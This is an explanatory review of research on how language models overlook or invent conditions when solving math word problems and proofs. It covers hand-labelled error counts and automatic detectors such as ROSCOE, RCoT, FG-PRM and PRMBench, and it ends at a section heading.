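Golovneva and colleagues provide better evidence. They had experts label 200 GSM8K solutions written by a 175-billion-parameter model from 2021–22, and they separated the two kinds of invention. The experts found steps that contradicted the problem in 56 solutions and steps that added unsupported information in only 8.

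If ChatGPT's 31 hallucinations split in the same proportion, about 27 would be substitutions and 4 would be additions. Overlooking would then be slightly more common than inventing, at 33 cases to 31. This estimate is rough because the models differ and some contradictions may concern facts that the answer doesn't need.

How errors are classified can therefore change which error appears more common in either study. Classification probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since even with misread conditions included, the ratio for Llama is about 1.2 to 1 rather than 5 to 1. To separate the effect of the model from that of the problems, a study would need to label one model's failures on both kinds of problem using the same rules.

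### Counts that used other categories

Most researchers who have labelled solutions by hand did not count overlooked and invented conditions separately. Golovneva and colleagues' experts could mark several errors in one solution. Besides the 56 contradictions and 8 additions, they found missing steps in 81 of the 200 solutions, commonsense errors in 58, incoherence in 57, redundant information in 13 and arithmetic errors in 7. A missing step may or may not leave out a stated fact, so the number of overlooked conditions is unknown.

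In 2022, Wei and colleagues sorted 50 wrong solutions that LaMDA 137B gave to GSM8K problems by the correction each one needed. Four needed only a calculator, 8 needed different numbers in the equations, 11 needed one more step and 27 needed substantial rewriting. Almost all of those 27 involved some misunderstanding of the text, and 8 were also incoherent.

In the example of wrong numbers, Jill works 50 weeks a year and coaches cheerleading for 15 hours a week at $30 an hour. LaMDA repeated these facts correctly but calculated her annual coaching hours as 15 × 30 instead of 15 × 50, using her hourly pay in place of the number of weeks.

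In the paper's example of a missing step, Kelian has one recipe with 20 instructions and another with twice as many, and must read both. LaMDA used the 20 to work out that the second recipe has 40 instructions, then gave 40 as the answer without adding the two, so it missed a step but didn't overlook a condition. Sorting errors by the repair they need is useful to someone improving a model, but it doesn't separate overlooking from hallucination.

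*Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) reports a manual review of GPT-4's solutions to 100 randomly chosen problems from a difficult benchmark. GPT-4 failed to retrieve a concept it needed in 34 solutions, made a computation error in 30, and turned the right concepts into the wrong equations or constraints in 15. One solution misunderstood the question, and 20 were perfect. An ignored condition would probably be counted among the 15 translation errors, but so would other mistakes, which means these figures can't be converted into a count of ignored conditions.

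Newer lists still combine the categories in different ways. In *K12Vista* (2025), a benchmark of school problems with images, "question misunderstanding" includes ignored constraints, while "hallucination" includes baseless assumptions, logical contradictions and false facts. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) uses "false premise" for false assumptions, misread units and several other errors, but puts missing steps under "false rule". Lana's stacks of 5 nickels instead of 8 could count as a misunderstanding or a hallucination in the first list, but would be a false premise in the second.

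Even a very large set of human labels may not help in counting overlooked or invented conditions. In PRM800K, people marked the individual steps of models' MATH solutions as right or wrong, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) notes that the dataset has no human labels for the type of error.

### How reliable the labels are

Researchers can check hand labels by having two people classify the same solutions independently and measuring how often they agree. Yoshida and colleagues don't report such a measure or say how many people did the labeling, and neither do Xue and colleagues when they describe their count. Inconsistent labeling is a real risk, because Xue and colleagues give opposite labels to two almost identical mistakes about dates. Their sample has only 6 cases of overlooking, so moving 3 solutions from hallucination to overlooking would increase that number by half.

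Yoshida and colleagues classified the solutions by hand because earlier studies had found language models unreliable at the task. They found that 15 of the 583 supposed failures were not errors by the model. Either the answer key was wrong, or the model's answer was correct but differed from the key in a detail such as whether it included a unit.

Golovneva and colleagues first tried anonymous crowd workers but struggled to get accurate labels from them, even with average pay above $30 an hour. They switched to five expert annotators, who spent about two and a half minutes on each example. The paper's description of this work doesn't include a figure for agreement between annotators either. Experts are less likely to label carelessly, but they can still disagree about whether a mistake is a contradiction, a hallucination or a missing step.

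Sampling only wrong answers creates another problem. The table above can show what share of failures involved an ignored condition, but not how often models ignore conditions overall. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *s* the share of wrong answers with the error, and *q* the share of right answers with it. The overall rate is

*ws* + (1 − *w*)*q*,

and a sample of wrong answers provides no information about *q*. For Llama on MATH, *w* is about 11.7% and *s* is 9.1%, so wrong answers with ignored conditions make up about 1.1% of the test set. If just 1% of the correct solutions also ignored a condition, the overall rate would be almost twice as high.

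Wei and colleagues also read correct answers, and their appendix includes one that LaMDA reached by coincidence. In the problem, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. LaMDA worked out that each group has 12 penguins and answered 12, without subtracting either group from 36 to find how many were still sunbathing. The answer is right only because the three groups are equal.

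Coincidences like this are rare when the answer is a number the model must produce itself, and more common in multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. But ignoring a limit can easily leave the answer unchanged, as with the truck that had room for 100 boxes. An invented quantity usually changes the answer, so samples of wrong answers could miss more overlooked conditions than invented ones.

### How rare the errors are on grade-school problems

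*Achieving >97% on GSM8K* (2024) reports in its title a score that leaves fewer than 40 wrong answers on the 1,319 test problems. It names misunderstanding of the text as the main remaining weakness of step-by-step solutions. Even if every wrong answer involved an overlooked or invented condition, these errors would affect fewer than 3% of the problems, and some of the remaining failures come from mistakes in the answer key.

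In Xue and colleagues' 2023 sample, 6% of failures involved overlooking a condition and 31% involved hallucination. If those proportions still hold, 40 failures in the whole test set would include roughly 2 overlooked conditions and 12 hallucinations. ChatGPT failed on about 21% of GSM8K in 2023, so the same proportions would have given about 17 overlooked conditions and 86 hallucinations. However, better models may well fail for different reasons, and the 2023 sample may not have come from GSM8K.

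Newer models now fail too few GSM8K problems for a precise count of error types. Researchers studying these models have turned to harder problems, where other kinds of error are also more common.

### Reasoning models on harder problems

In *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, Boye and Moell (2025) tested eight models on 50 new high-school-level word problems and read the solutions as well as the answers. The eight included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models, meaning they are trained to write long chains of thought before they answer. The newer models were more accurate, but all eight made errors, and common errors included unwarranted assumptions. Some solutions reached the correct answer through faulty logic. This is good evidence that models still invented premises in early 2025, but the study doesn't provide a ratio to compare with those for ChatGPT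 and Llama.

Proofs leave more room for unsupported claims because graders assess the argument itself. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) reports on models' attempts at the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Flawed logic was the most common problem, and the models were generally strong at algebra and arithmetic. OpenAI's o3-mini often skipped essential steps by calling them "trivial". A skipped step may be true but unproved, so it isn't necessarily a hallucination. But if it is false, the rest of the proof relies on an invented premise.

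Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025), in *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, classified the wrong answers that a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, gave to problems from the AIME, an American high-school competition. The problems were in nine languages other than English. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro labeled the most critical mistake in each answer, and native speakers checked 20 answers in each of four languages. The researchers report high agreement but give no figure.

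When the model reasoned in English, 47.6% of its errors were faulty reasoning steps and 21.4% were conceptual. The "problem comprehension" category covers misread constraints, goals and terms. On Latvian problems, these comprehension errors made up about 34% of the total, whether the model reasoned in Latvian or in English. The categories don't separate ignored constraints from changed ones, and none is specifically for invented conditions.

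The clearest recent description of invented premises concerns research-level mathematics. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (June 2026), Banerjee and Bhattacharjee examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash for questions from First Proof, a set of ten problems that arose in mathematicians' own research. All eight proofs failed, and each relied on at least one important claim without proving it or citing a source. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee call this "premise smuggling" because the model typically presents the claim as background knowledge.

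One question asks whether applying a certain shift to a probability distribution from quantum field theory gives an equivalent distribution. It doesn't, but Gemini answered that it does. Gemini's proof starts from the claim that the original distribution is equivalent to a simpler, Gaussian one, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". This claim is false in three dimensions, the case in the question. The rest of the proof follows correctly from it.

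This fits the definition of hallucination, since neither the problem nor established mathematics supports the premise. It is much harder to spot than a 16-pound box, because the reader has to know the field to tell a standard result from a false one. Checking the proof's citations wouldn't help, since the false claim had none.

In four of the eight proofs, the unsupported premise had no telltale phrase such as "standard result". In some of these, the model used a real theorem where its requirements don't hold. Llama's most common error on MATH was similar. Yoshida and colleagues describe it as using a theorem whose prerequisites aren't met or mishandling its conclusion. A solution that uses a theorem whose prerequisites fail relies on a false premise, usually without stating it. Counting these premises would raise the rate of hallucination in the Llama study, but would also make it harder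 to distinguish inventing a condition from reasoning badly.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also describe a substitution in a research-level question, taken from First Proof's own reports on stronger models. The question specified "interpolation" versions of certain polynomials, but in some runs the model used the ordinary versions without saying so, and therefore solved a different, already known problem.

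The eight proofs aren't enough to tell how common these errors are. Only one person read them, no second reader checked the labels, and they cover just three questions, which the researchers chose partly because other models had made such errors on them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote the proofs, was also weaker than GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the systems in the First Proof tests. Fabricated citations were the more prominent failure in those tests, but the eight proofs had no confirmed case of one.

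## Detecting the errors by comparing the solution with the problem

Labelling solutions by hand is slow, so researchers have also built automatic checkers that compare a solution with its problem. To catch both errors, a checker has to confirm that every condition in the solution comes from the problem, which catches invented conditions, and that the solution uses every condition in the problem, which catches overlooked ones. A checker that did only the first would pass ChatGPT's answer of 40 for Mary's plants.

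### Scoring by similarity

Golovneva and colleagues built both directions of comparison into *ROSCOE*. Their scores rely on an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers called a vector. Sentences with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite ways.

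The alignment of a sentence *x* with a text *Y* depends on the sentence in *Y* that comes closest to *x*:

align(*x* → *Y*) = (1 + highest cosine between *x* and any sentence of *Y*) / 2.

The result lies between 0 and 1. A step whose best match has a cosine of 0.8 gets 0.9, and one with a best cosine of 0 still gets 0.5. Four of the scores built on alignment, including the hallucination score described earlier, relate to overlooked and invented conditions. A low value on any of them indicates an error.

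| Score | How it is calculated | Needs a correct reference solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | average of align(step → problem) over the solution's steps | no |
| Informativeness | mean of faithfulness and the average of align(sentence → solution) over the problem's sentences | no |
| Hallucination | 1 − the largest value, over the steps, of (1 − align(step → problem)) × (1 − align(step → reference)) | yes |
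| Missing step | lowest value of align(reference step → solution) | yes |

Faithfulness measures only how well each step of the solution aligns with the problem, so it cannot directly detect an omission. Informativeness also measures how well each sentence of the problem aligns with the solution, but averaging dilutes the effect of an omission. Mary's problem has five sentences. Suppose that leaving out the new plants lowers the alignment of the sentence about them from 0.9 to 0.7. The average over the five sentences falls by 0.04, and informativeness falls by only 0.02 because it gives that average half the weight. Another sentence is "Mary is an avid gardener". A correct solution need not mention her hobby, so this sentence could lower the solution's score by as much as a real omission would.

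The missing-step score avoids the dilution by using only the worst match. But it uses a reference solution instead of the problem, so someone must already have solved the problem correctly. It also doesn't distinguish a skipped step from an overlooked condition.

To test the scores, Golovneva and colleagues planted errors in half of a set of correct solutions and checked whether those solutions scored lower than the intact ones. They measured this with a correlation called Somers' *D*. Imagine every possible pair of one altered and one intact solution. *D* is the share of pairs that the score ranks correctly minus the share that it ranks wrongly, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means no better than guessing. On MATH, with a general-purpose embedding model, the two scores that need no reference gave these results:

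| Planted error | Faithfulness | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Step from another solution inserted | 0.362 | 0.231 |
| Step removed | 0.070 | 0.118 |
| One number replaced at random | 0.060 | 0.085 |

A *D* of 0.362 corresponds to ranking about 68% of pairs correctly, counting ties as half, and a *D* of 0.060 corresponds to about 53%. The 68% probably overstates how well faithfulness would detect real inventions, because a step copied from an unrelated solution is usually about something else, whereas an invented traffic jam on Tony's trip to the store fits the story. For removed steps, informativeness did somewhat better than faithfulness, as its design would suggest, but it ranked only about 56% of pairs correctly. Golovneva and colleagues acknowledge that their reference-free scores don't consistently identify missing steps.

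Scores that use a reference solution looked nearly perfect. The missing-step score reached a *D* of 1.000 on MATH for the type of planted error it detected best. However, each intact solution in this test was the reference, so the score compared the reference with itself. A correct solution by a real model would be worded differently and might use a different method, which would lower its score even without an error.

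Real errors were harder to detect. On the 200 GSM8K solutions that experts had labelled, no reference-free *ROSCOE* score correlated above 0.64 with any type of error. Users also can't apply one cutoff to every dataset, because typical scores differ between datasets. For repeated steps, a cutoff that worked on one dataset would have marked almost every solution in another as faulty, including the intact ones.

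### Why a changed number may go unnoticed

An embedding model that captures a sentence's general meaning should place "each box weighs 15 pounds" and "each box weighs 16 pounds" very close together, so ChatGPT's invented weight would barely lower the alignment. Neither *ROSCOE* nor the embedding studies discussed here tested that pair of sentences, but two results support this inference.

One is the low correlation for randomly replaced numbers on MATH, though the replaced number could also be an intermediate result, so this doesn't test stated conditions alone. The other comes from *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two candidate answers that differed only in the number, for example a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model passed if it placed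 the question closer to the correct answer. Average accuracy across all models and number formats was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

On two-digit whole numbers, like those in the bridge problem, Deng and colleagues measured 49.9% for MPNet and 51.9% for a version of SimCSE. Golovneva and colleagues used models from both families. But the financial test is harder than telling two numbers apart, because the model's vectors must also reflect that 20 is more than 15. A model could fail the test and still give "15 pounds" and "16 pounds" slightly different vectors.

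Golovneva and colleagues also trained an embedding model on solutions with planted errors, including altered numbers and operations. On ASDiv, where each solution is a single equation, the best alignment-based correlation rose from 0.198 with the general-purpose model to 0.879 with the trained one. But the training and test errors came from the same set of rules, so the improvement may not carry over to errors that language models make themselves.

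*ROSCOE* has another score, which uses a model trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. On MATH, the scores based on contradiction had a correlation of at most 0.331 with any type of planted error, even though this approach seems better suited to changed numbers, since "16 pounds" contradicts "15 pounds".

### Rebuilding the problem from the solution

Xue and colleagues replaced vectors with questions to a language model. Their method, RCoT (short for "reversing chain-of-thought"), has ChatGPT work backwards from its own solution:

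1. ChatGPT receives the solution without the original problem and writes a problem that would lead to it.
2. It splits the original problem and the reconstructed one into two lists of conditions. The prompt tells it to list all necessary conditions and leave out any that are unrelated to the calculations.
3. For every condition on either list, it decides whether the condition follows mathematically from the other list. An original condition that doesn't follow counts as overlooked, and a reconstructed one that doesn't follow counts as hallucinated.
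4. It decides whether the two problems ask for the same thing. If they don't, the solution has misinterpreted the question.

If ChatGPT finds no mismatch, the method treats the solution as correct. Otherwise, it sends the mismatches back to ChatGPT as feedback for a second attempt.

The list from the reconstructed problem stands in for *U*, the premises the solution relies on. Checking whether a condition *follows* from a list matches the definitions of the two errors much more closely than checking whether the list contains a similar sentence.

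For the solution that left out Mary's new plants, ChatGPT wrote a problem in which Mary has 40 window ledges with 2 plants on each and gives away 1 plant from each ledge. The remaining steps, worked through by hand, give four conditions for the original problem and three for the reconstruction. Six of these seven conditions follow from the other problem's list. The original problem's condition about the 18 new plants does not, so it counts as overlooked. Both problems ask how many plants Mary will have left, so the questions match.

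The method can also catch a misreading that keeps every number from the problem. In one problem, 90 people form groups of 9, and in 3/5 of the groups each member brings back 2 seashells. Six groups of 9 people bring back 108 shells, but ChatGPT counted 2 shells per group and answered 12. Its reconstruction included the condition that "each group brought back 2 seashells", which was flagged as unsupported in the comparison. A checker that only searched the solution for 90, 9, 3/5 and 2 would have missed the error, because all four numbers appear there.

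Comparing the questions can reveal errors that don't appear in the condition lists. One problem begins "It is 4/19/1969 today" and asks for today's date, but ChatGPT worked out tomorrow's. The reconstructed problem has the same condition as the original, and only the question differs. Xue and colleagues give this as an example of hallucination, although their own procedure would classify it as a misinterpreted question.

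### When one mismatch has two explanations

Xue and colleagues acknowledge that when Step 3 finds no match for an original condition, ChatGPT may have overlooked it or replaced it with an invented one. A mismatch in both directions, like the one Lana's stacks of nickels produced, doesn't prove a substitution, because a solution that forgot Mary's 18 new plants and separately invented 5 wilted ones would produce the same pattern. The method can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't pair an unmatched condition on one list with its replacement on the other.

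When a solution replaces one condition with another, the method may also report only the ignored condition or only the invented one. In the problem about Kelly's games, the original total of 140 doesn't follow from the reconstructed conditions, and the reconstructed 140 *more* doesn't follow from the original ones, but the feedback didn't list the original condition as ignored. The label for a substitution therefore depends on ChatGPT's separate yes-or-no answers, which can be inconsistent.

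### How many errors the method found

Xue and colleagues applied the method to the 100 wrong solutions they had sorted by hand and counted how often it found the reason for the error.

| Type of error | Solutions | Reason found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooking | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Hallucination | 31 | 16 | 52% |
| Misinterpreted question | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Other | 55 | 0 | 0% |

They conclude that the method detects overlooking and misinterpretation better than hallucination. Six cases of overlooking are too few to support the conclusion about that error. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 44% to 97% for overlooking and 35% to 68% for hallucination. A two-sided Fisher exact test, which suits small counts, gives *p* ≈ 0.21 for the difference. If the method detected both errors equally well, a difference at least this unlikely would occur about one time in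 five.

The method's design explains why it caught none of the other errors. Suppose a solution multiplies 40 by 2 and gets 90. The problem reconstructed from it still has 40 ledges with 2 plants on each, so it matches the original and the method misses the miscalculation. Across all 100 wrong solutions, the method found the reason in 26. A solution that passes the comparison is therefore far from certain to be right, even though the method treats it as correct.

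Splitting the problems into conditions was essential. Xue and colleagues also tested a variant in which ChatGPT compared the two complete problems directly, which can miss errors. In one example, Rebecca has 99 bananas, 9 eggs and 27 marbles and wants to split her *eggs* into groups of 3, which makes 3 groups. The reconstructed problem splits all the items into groups of 3, which would make 45. The direct comparison found the problems essentially the same, but checking the conditions separately revealed that the grouping applied only to the eggs.

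The researchers measured the variant by ChatGPT's accuracy after it had received the feedback and revised its solutions:

| Version | GSM8K | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 79.0% | 51.3% | 76.7% |
| Full method | 82.0% | 55.5% | 79.6% |
| Without comparing questions | 80.9% | 54.6% | 79.2% |
| Without comparing conditions | 80.1% | 53.5% | 78.1% |
| Direct comparison of whole problems | 74.2% | 49.6% | 76.1% |

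Direct comparison did worse than no checking at all. On GSM8K, accuracy was 74.2% with direct comparison and 79.0% without checking. ChatGPT revises a solution only after the comparison reports a mismatch, so if both versions started from the same solutions, direct comparison must have raised false alarms on at least 4.8% of the problems, or about 6% of the correct solutions. The true rate could be much higher, since ChatGPT may have kept its correct answer after some false alarms and corrected some wrong answers.

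### Errors in the comparison itself

The full method can go wrong at its first step, because a language model writes the reconstruction and can add or lose conditions. Mary's reconstructed problem puts the ledges in her "apartment", although the original problem mentions a large country home and the solution mentions neither. The invented detail is harmless as long as ChatGPT leaves it off the list of conditions.

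The problem about Danny's bottle caps is a more serious case. ChatGPT's solution added the 71 caps he found to the 28 he has now. In its reconstruction, Danny found 28 caps and now has 71, and he found 16 wrappers and now has 24. The reconstructed problem's answer is 71 − 24 = 47, but the solution's answer was 59. Comparing the lists would still reveal a mismatch, but the feedback would wrongly attribute to ChatGPT's solution the assumption that Danny found 28 caps at the park.

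The method made a similar mistake on the problem about the "crazy silly school" series. ChatGPT's reconstruction described a person who owns 11 books and 21 movies, and the method reported this as the wrong condition. The solution's actual error was subtracting from 17 watched movies instead of 21.

A reconstruction can also lose a condition that the solution used. A correct but brief solution might begin with "Mary has 98 plants" and subtract 40. A problem rebuilt from this text would probably start with 98 plants and omit that 18 of them were new, so the method would report the 18 as overlooked. Such false alarms would be especially common with models that skip obvious steps.

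Xue and colleagues offer some evidence that reconstruction works when the solution is right. On datasets where ChatGPT was more accurate, its reconstructed problems tended to be more similar to the originals. But they compared averages for whole datasets, which also differ in style and length, and the pattern has exceptions. ChatGPT solved 66.7% of the date problems and 51.3% of AQuA, yet the similarity was lower for the date problems (79.1 against 84.4 out of 100). They also measured similarity with an MPNet embedding model, and its score may barely change when a number in the problem does. A better test would be to count how often ChatGPT fails to recover the original conditions from solutions already known to be correct.

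Conditions that a solver rightly ignores can also cause false alarms. The correct solution to Danny's problem is 28 − 16 = 12, and a problem rebuilt from it would probably leave out what he found at the park. If ChatGPT lists those 71 caps and 24 wrappers as conditions of the original problem, they will have no match and count as overlooked. To prevent this, the prompt tells ChatGPT to exclude conditions unrelated to the calculations. But ChatGPT then has to judge which numbers matter, and it got Danny's problem wrong by misjudging that.

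The detection table includes only wrong solutions, so it can't show how often such false alarms occur. Even a low rate could produce many of them, because most solutions are correct. At ChatGPT's 79% accuracy on GSM8K, 1,000 problems would yield 790 correct solutions and 210 wrong ones. If the method found the reason for 26% of the errors, as it did in the sample of 100, it would find about 55. If it also raised false alarms on 7% of the correct solutions, there would be about as many false alarms as errors found. For a model that solves 97% of the problems, the method would find about 8 errors per 1,000 problems at the same detection rate, and a false-alarm rate of 0.8% would produce as many false alarms.

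The rise in accuracy to 82.0% shows that the feedback fixed more answers than it spoiled, but not how many correct solutions it questioned. Anyone using the method to count errors, and not just to improve answers, would need that number.

### Errors that a model corrects later

The solutions in these examples are short, and ChatGPT rarely revises anything in them. Reasoning models write much longer chains of thought, in which a model may invent a fact and later withdraw it, or first use an overlooked condition after many steps. The finished solution no longer relies on the withdrawn fact, and the condition still counts as used. A checker that evaluates each step once and never updates the result would get both cases wrong.

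In *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) address this by treating hallucination as a state that can begin and end. They use the word for any incorrect or unsupported content. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled each step by whether it introduces an error and whether errors have compromised the reasoning up to that point. Under their rules, a chain should enter the compromised state only at a faulty step and leave it only at a sound one.

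The two labels often differ. In the chains from an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 13.7% of the steps introduced an error, but 27.6% were in the compromised state, so at least half of the compromised steps were sound when judged alone. In the bridge problem, for example, the division of 1,245 pounds by 16 is correct, and only the earlier premise is false.

One of their examples asks when the person who said "I think, therefore I am" lived. The model identifies Descartes, then drifts into the irrelevant question of where he was born and makes up several claims, including one about a town that doesn't exist. After seven faulty steps, it returns to the dates and correctly answers 1596 to 1650. It never retracts the false claims, but its answer doesn't depend on them, so the labels mark the reasoning as recovered.

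Lu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to estimate the state from the model's internal activations while it writes. For the Descartes chain, the estimated probability of a compromised state rose from 0.22 to 0.77 within two steps and peaked at about 0.88. After the model returned to the dates, the estimate fell slowly and was still 0.71 at the end of the chain. With the researchers' cutoff of 0.5, the classifier would have rejected a correct answer. More generally, they found that the estimate can rise quickly after an error but falls only after several sound steps.

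At the end of a chain, the classifier classified the outcome correctly about 78% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 88% for the DeepSeek model. But 73% of Llama's answers were wrong, so if the test set had the same proportion of errors, predicting an error every time would have been almost as accurate.

These results may not carry over to arithmetic. The questions came from collections of general reasoning and multi-step factual questions, and the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. The labels also had to agree with the final answer, so a chain that reached the right answer by coincidence had to be labeled as ending in the "recovered" or "never compromised" state. LaMDA's solution about the sunbathing penguins, which reached 12 without the necessary subtraction, would have received one of these labels.

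Lu and colleagues didn't label overlooked conditions separately, and these would be hard to detect step by step. In the egg problem, a solver who lists 157 as the first candidate hasn't yet made a mistake, because they could apply the minimum of 200 in the next step and move on to 313. The solver has overlooked the minimum only if the solution ends without using it. RCoT checks the solution once it is complete, but Xue and colleagues designed it for much shorter solutions. If RCoT rebuilt the problem from a long chain, the rebuilt problem might include premises that the model had already withdrawn, and RCoT would then report an error that the model had corrected.

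## How well detectors and judges find planted errors

Xue and colleagues could test their method on only six cases of overlooking, because their 100 wrong solutions contained no more. Researchers who need more cases plant one error of a known type in a correct solution, then check whether a detector notices the error and names it. Because they know the place and type of every error, they can score thousands of verdicts without reading each solution.

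If a planted error changes the final answer, a detector can catch it by solving the problem itself and comparing answers, without finding the flaw in the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) describes a test that separates checking the reasoning from checking the answer, using 3,600 edited versions of 720 correct solutions. One edit deletes the last quarter of the reasoning and puts the correct answer back at the end, while another changes only the answer. A judge that only checks the answer will pass the shortened solution, which a judge that reads the steps should object to.

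### Noticing an error and naming it

The EIC-Math dataset contains 1,800 wrong solutions. For each of nine error types, Li, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 alter 100 solutions from GSM8K and 100 from MathQA, another collection of word problems. Human evaluators checked 180 of these and found that 92.5% met the requirements. Models then had four tasks: say whether a solution contains an error, find the first wrong step, name the type of error, and correct the solution.

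The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and much better ones have replaced them. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4 did best, averaging 0.860 for hallucinations and 0.608 for missing steps across the four tasks. The averages over six models were 0.456 for hallucinations and 0.305 for missing steps.

| Task | Missing step | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether there is an error | 0.557 | 0.609 |
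| Find the first wrong step | 0.320 | 0.408 |
| Name the type of error | 0.029 | 0.433 |
| Correct the solution | 0.313 | 0.372 |

Naming the type of error accounts for two-thirds of the difference between the averages. In the naming task, the models judged 76% of the solutions with a missing step to be wrong, but labeled only 3% of them correctly. GPT-4 noticed the two types of error about equally often, catching 93.5% of the missing steps and 96.8% of the hallucinations.

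Of the 348 times GPT-3.5 classified a missing step on GSM8K, it chose "calculation error" 132 times, "context value error" 71 times and "missing step" only 4 times. It labeled 358 of 509 hallucinations correctly and most often mislabeled the rest as context value errors. It also mislabeled many other types of error as calculation errors.

Li, Wang and colleagues attribute the low score for missing steps to the need to go through the whole solution to see whether an essential step is absent. They also tried putting "missing step" first in the list of labels, and accuracy stayed low. But GPT-3.5 chose this label only 10 times in 3,359 classifications, so the score partly reflects how rarely it used the label at all. A missing step can also fit another label. When the solution about Tony's trips to the store leaves his 2 hours unconverted, a grader could reasonably call that a unit conversion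 error.

Two features of the dataset make the noticing scores look better than they would in ordinary grading. The researchers discarded altered solutions whose final answer stayed right, so GPT-4 could have caught many missing steps just by solving the problem. The noticing scores also come only from wrong solutions, so a model that rejected every solution would get a perfect score. LLaMA-2-7B noticed 82% of the missing steps, close to GPT-4's figure, but its average over the four tasks was only 0.236. In a separate test with equal numbers of right and wrong GSM8K solutions, GPT-4's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, ranged from 0.672 to 0.875 depending on the prompt's wording.

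### One detector for each type of hallucination

EIC-Math tests general-purpose models, which have to choose among nine labels. Li, Luo and Du trained six process reward models for *FG-PRM*, each of which only has to decide whether a step contains a different type of hallucination.

The researchers generated the training data in two stages. A language model first checked whether a given type of error could be introduced at a step in a correct solution. A step that only does arithmetic, for example, offers little opportunity for a false historical fact. Llama-3-70B then wrote a next step containing the error, given the problem, the correct steps up to that point, instructions and two examples. This produced 12,000 examples each from GSM8K and MATH. Because the planted error is always a newly written step, the procedure cannot create a solution whose only fault is an omission.

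The table shows the detectors' precision and recall on planted errors in MATH solutions. Precision is the share of a detector's reports that were right, and recall is the share of the planted errors it found.

| Type of hallucination | FG-PRM precision | FG-PRM recall | GPT-3.5 precision | GPT-3.5 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context inconsistency | 0.428 | 0.571 | 0.403 | 0.440 |
| Logical inconsistency | 0.513 | 0.597 | 0.488 | 0.600 |
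| Instruction inconsistency | 0.528 | 0.560 | 0.450 | 0.460 |
| Calculation error | 0.413 | 0.546 | 0.424 | 0.541 |
| Factual inconsistency | 0.403 | 0.462 | 0.412 | 0.477 |
| Fabrication | 0.589 | 0.635 | 0.890 | 0.920 |

Fabrications stood out in the results for the two general-purpose models in the test. GPT-3.5 found 92% of them, and Claude 3 Haiku found 99%. This may be because the instructions for planting fabrications suggest inventing institutes, treaties and survey results, such as a study of how many adults dream in black and white. Such a claim looks out of place in a MATH solution, whereas an invented detail like 5 wilted plants would fit naturally into the problem about Mary's ledges.

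Context inconsistencies, such as writing 3 apples when the problem says 2, were much harder for the same models to find. Claude found 52.5% of them. A detector has to compare the step with the problem to catch one, because the step can look ordinary by itself.

Li, Luo and Du also tested detectors on real errors. Five experts labeled ChatGPT's solutions, 50 for each type of hallucination. On context inconsistencies, FG-PRM had an F1 score of 0.526, compared with 0.394 for an ordinary process reward model. It also scored highest on logical inconsistencies, but ChatGPT and Claude were slightly better on false facts and fabrications, which Li, Luo and Du attribute to those models' greater size and knowledge.

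The detectors also helped choose among solutions. Llama-3-70B wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and taking its most frequent answer gave 88% accuracy on GSM8K and 48% on MATH. Choosing the solution with the best FG-PRM score raised this to 93–94% and 57–58%, depending on the detectors' underlying model. The error-type labels contributed to this gain, since a single detector trained on the same planted errors without them reached only 89–90% and 54%.

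Removing the fabrication detector lowered accuracy by 2 points on both collections, and removing the context-inconsistency detector lowered it by 3. None of the six detectors is designed to detect overlooked conditions, so there is no such figure for them.

### Missing prerequisites in PRMBench

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *PRMBENCH* by having GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to MATH problems to contain errors, which gave 6,216 cases in nine categories. One category, "prerequisite sensitivity", has 756 cases in which the reasoning lacks a critical premise, assumption or necessary condition.

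Process reward models and general-purpose models marked each step as right or wrong. Their scores combine performance on right and wrong steps, and random guessing scores about 50. The table compares missing prerequisites with two kinds of error written into a step. The scores for o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 come from a sample of 394 cases across all categories.

| Grader | Missing prerequisite | Contradiction of an established fact | Contradiction of another step |
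|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81.6 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.3 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| GPT-4o | 62.5 | 72.0 | 69.7 |
| o1-mini | 61.8 | 74.5 | 67.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 60.3 | 73.7 | 71.1 |
| Average of 14 open process reward models | 54.4 | 61.5 | 58.1 |

Every model in the table did worse on missing prerequisites, and the average process reward model was only slightly better than chance. People found them only a little harder than the other errors. The human scores are rough, though, because three volunteers shared the nine categories and each category had 50 sampled cases.

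The position of errors may explain part of the gap for the process reward models. Some of them caught late errors better than early ones, and missing prerequisites first appeared at about step 6 on average, compared with step 8 for contradictions of fact. Position can't explain the results for the proprietary general-purpose models, whose accuracy hardly depended on it.

The category also covers more than overlooked facts from the problem. Its definition includes "missing conditions or prerequisite mistakes", and the missing condition can also be a requirement of a theorem. A missing condition is counted only through the written steps that its absence affects, which average 2.5 per solution.

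### Judges that pass solutions with a deleted step

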